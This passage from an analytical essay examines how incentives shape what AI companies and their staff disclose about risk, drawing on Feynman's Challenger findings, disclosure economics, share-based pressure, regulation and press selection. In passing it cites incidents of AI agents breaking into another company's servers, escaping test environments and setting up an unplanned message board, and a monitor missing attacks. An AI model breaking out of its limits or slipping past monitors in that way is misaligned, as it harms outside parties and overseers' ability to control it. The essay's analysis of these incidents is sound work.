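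NASA eventually flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles, so the engineers were much closer.

Feynman also collected estimates of the chance that the main engines would cause a mission to fail.

| Who made the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
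| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The Marshall engineers reported to the managers, whose estimate of the risk of failure was over 300 times lower. The Decision Lab suggests that engineers made their estimates more favourable when they reported to their bosses, who then embellished them further. That is possible, but the managers Feynman described seem not to have started from the engineers' estimates. A NASA document argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be. An AI company would make the same mistake if it reasoned that its model must be safe because its safety framework forbids releasing unsafe ones.

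People close to the work are not always the pessimists. Rocketdyne's engineers knew the engines well, but they also worked for the company that sold them, and their estimate was far more optimistic than that of NASA's own engineers.

NASA's standards had slipped as well. It seems to have originally certified an engine for a given running time only if two sample engines had each run twice that long without failure. When turbine blades began to crack, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which the earliest cracks had appeared. Officials then argued that a crack didn't count as a failure unless the blade actually broke, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. They used similar reasoning about the rubber seals in the booster rockets. Hot gas had eroded a seal a third of the way to the point where it would fail, and officials called this a "safety factor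 of three". Feynman answered that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning.

Some events at AI companies resemble this. Anthropic doubled the interval between its tests after missing a deadline, though it did so openly. Like the erosion, the message board that an OpenAI team noticed in May 2026 was a sign that something was behaving in a way nobody had planned. But nothing suggests that OpenAI's leaders took its apparent harmlessness as proof of safety.

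AI companies could easily measure whether their engineers and executives differ about risk as NASA's did. They could ask each group separately for the probability of the same event, such as an agent escaping from a test environment within a year, and publish both sets of answers. The answers would need to be numbers, because a phrase such as "very low but not negligible" would hide the gap.

### Careers, shares and departures

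The evidence is mixed on whether ambitious people hide bad news from their bosses. Of the studies Barndt reviewed, two linked ambition to less accurate or more distorted reporting, while two others found that it mattered little. Trust had a much clearer effect. Staff who trusted their superiors were more open with them in every study of the question.

Employees with a large stake in an AI company can lose money by raising safety concerns. Suppose an engineer owns $2 million of shares, and her warning would delay a launch and lower their value by 5%. Speaking up would cost her $100,000. OpenAI's old exit terms were a cruder version of this pressure, because they put a former employee's entire stake at risk.

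Shares can also give people a reason to speak up. If the fault is likely to cause a scandal that halves the company's value, the same engineer could lose $1 million by keeping quiet. Equity therefore discourages warnings mainly when the harm would fall on outsiders, or when nobody would trace it back to the company.

Departures can raise average confidence within a company even if nobody changes their mind. In a hypothetical research team of 100 people, 30 doubt that the company's safety plan will work. Each year a third of the doubters and a tenth of the others leave, and the company hires nobody. After two years, about 13 of the remaining 70 people are doubters, so their share has fallen from 30% to 19%. An internal survey would show growing confidence in the plan, and an executive could truthfully cite it.

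OpenAI lost many of its safety researchers in 2024, which probably left its remaining staff somewhat less worried on average. Leike went to Anthropic, and if other doubters did the same, they would have made its staff more worried on average, which may partly explain why Anthropic's staff are so open about their fears. People who leave a company can also speak more freely than those who stay, so departures can make the public record more alarming even as they make the company sound more confident inside.

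### Reading silence as bad news

If companies hide bad news, the public could assume the worst about anything the companies don't publish. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this argument in 1981.

Suppose five companies have each run the same safety test and scored 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 out of 100. Each can publish its score or stay silent, but none can lie about it. If they all stay silent, the public assumes that each scored the average, 50, so the companies with 70 and 90 have a reason to publish. Once they do, the silent companies average 30, so the company with 50 publishes too. The remaining two average 20, so the company with 30 also publishes. Only the company that scored 10 has nothing to gain by publishing, and the public can infer from its silence that it scored badly.

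The argument fails when outsiders can't tell whether a company has a result to hide. Suppose half of all companies never ran the test, and the public expects that they would have scored average. If the companies that scored 10 and 30 stay silent too, most silent companies still have nothing to report, and the public's best guess for a silent company's score is about 41. A company that scored 30 therefore looks better if it stays silent, so it has no reason to disclose its result.

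Dangerous-capability tests on unreleased models are mostly in this second category, because the public doesn't know which tests a company has run. OpenAI's promise of computing power for alignment is closer to the first, because the company must know roughly how much it has used for this. OpenAI's silence about the amount is therefore more telling, though it could have an innocent motive, such as keeping competitors from working out how many chips it has.

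A fairly modest rule requiring companies to publish a list of the safety tests they had run, even without the results, would let readers know when results were missing.

Writers on AI safety forums make a similar argument without the mathematics. They say that information a company keeps private is more likely to make it look bad, and they warn against assuming that a problem is under control just because outsiders can't see it. This is a sound general guide, but AI companies also hide facts that would make them look good, including what their unreleased models can do and how their best security works. A company might keep the details of an excellent monitoring system secret because publishing them would help people evade it. The argument works best for facts that a company could publish easily and safely, such as how many people work on alignment.

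### Warnings as advertising, and as a route to regulation

A company can also gain by exaggerating the danger, because telling investors that a product might one day overpower humanity implies that it is extremely powerful. On this view, executives at AI companies are less frightened in private than they sound in public, which is the opposite of what happened in Afghanistan.

The theory explains vague warnings about future AI better than it explains specific admissions. News that OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers seems unlikely to attract customers. The warnings also predate the products. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He may have learned since then that such warnings are good for business, and a person can repeat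 a sincere belief more often because it is profitable.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November 2026 proposals for regulating frontier developers "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). Regulatory capture happens when an industry gets the government to write or enforce rules for the industry's benefit. An expensive safety rule can benefit established companies by keeping out competitors. For example, a rule that costs every developer $50 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic but might force a start-up to close.

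This is a real risk with any rule an established company supports. Lawmakers can reduce it by applying the strictest duties only to the largest developers, as California did. Safety advocates complained that Anthropic's draft federal bill was too weak, which is some evidence that the company's interests don't simply favour strict rules. Sacks and these critics could both be partly right, because a company might want rules that burden its competitors but barely affect its own plans.

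Neither motive would make the warnings false. Smoke alarm companies profit from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Like a claim that executives are hiding danger, a claim that they exaggerate it would need evidence that their private views differ from their public statements. One example would be a dated message in which an executive privately dismisses a risk that the company was then describing as grave, but no such message has surfaced.

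Senator Bernie Moreno, a Republican from Ohio, has attacked the warnings as alarmist and inconsistent. On 5 October 2026, shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public, he wrote to Amodei that he didn't understand how the company could ask Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction. *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moreno cited Coxon's resignation, Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% and Amodei's own 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Moreno accused Amodei of an instinct to "wreak havoc" on public discussion of AI.

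Moreno's complaint is hard to reconcile with the theory that the warnings are advertising, because warnings that spread panic would be a strange way to sell shares. They might, however, frighten voters and impress investors at the same time. Amodei would presumably answer the charge of inconsistency with his usual argument that a careful company has to stay near the front. A reader can reject that argument and still think it better for investors to hear about the danger.

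### What investors and regulators require

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to describe the main risks of investing. If its offering documents leave out something important, investors who lose money can sue without having to prove that the company meant to mislead them. Nobody sues a company for warning about a disaster that never happened, so lawyers tend to list every danger they can think of. Stan notes, for instance, that Anthropic's prospectus warned about risks from US government action. An alarming sentence in such a document is weak evidence of private alarm, because the company might have included it whatever its executives believed.

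Securities law is more useful for encouraging disclosure when something has already gone wrong. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing security problems as only possible after it had found one. By the same logic, an AI company with public shareholders would be unwise to write that its agents "could" escape a test environment if they already had. This gives Anthropic a stronger legal reason than it had before November 2026 to be specific about its failures, at least those large enough to matter to investors.

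Consumer law also penalises false reassurance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force changes to how it designs its models.

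The FTC's inquiry might produce the internal messages that most of the AI cases lack. It could also make companies more guarded, because making fewer safety claims is an easier way to avoid deceptive ones than telling the truth. Florida's lawsuit has already used OpenAI's published warnings about GPT-4 as evidence against the company. A cautious lawyer who read that complaint might advise the next company to publish a shorter system card. Investigators could limit this effect by counting candid disclosures in a company's favour, as California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith partly does.

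### Who takes safety jobs, and who reaches reporters

People who worry about AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety. Suppose one in ten AI researchers is very worried, and the worried ones are five times as likely as the others to choose safety work. About 36% of safety researchers would then be very worried before seeing any test results. A journalist who interviewed safety researchers would get a more alarming picture than one who interviewed AI researchers at random.

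Press coverage adds a second selection effect, because reporters look for conflict and contented employees seldom contact them. Coxon's claim that companies were gambling with people's lives reached a very large audience. Garriga-Alonso quit because he was optimistic, which makes a much less dramatic story.

This bias affects only some kinds of evidence. It might explain why Hubinger's estimate of the danger is higher than a typical machine learning researcher's, though he may also have learned things in his job that the typical researcher doesn't know. It explains less about Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, or about the chief scientists who signed the July letter. And it can't explain away a test result, such as a monitor missing three attacks out of fifty, because the result doesn't depend on whether the tester is optimistic or pessimistic about AI.
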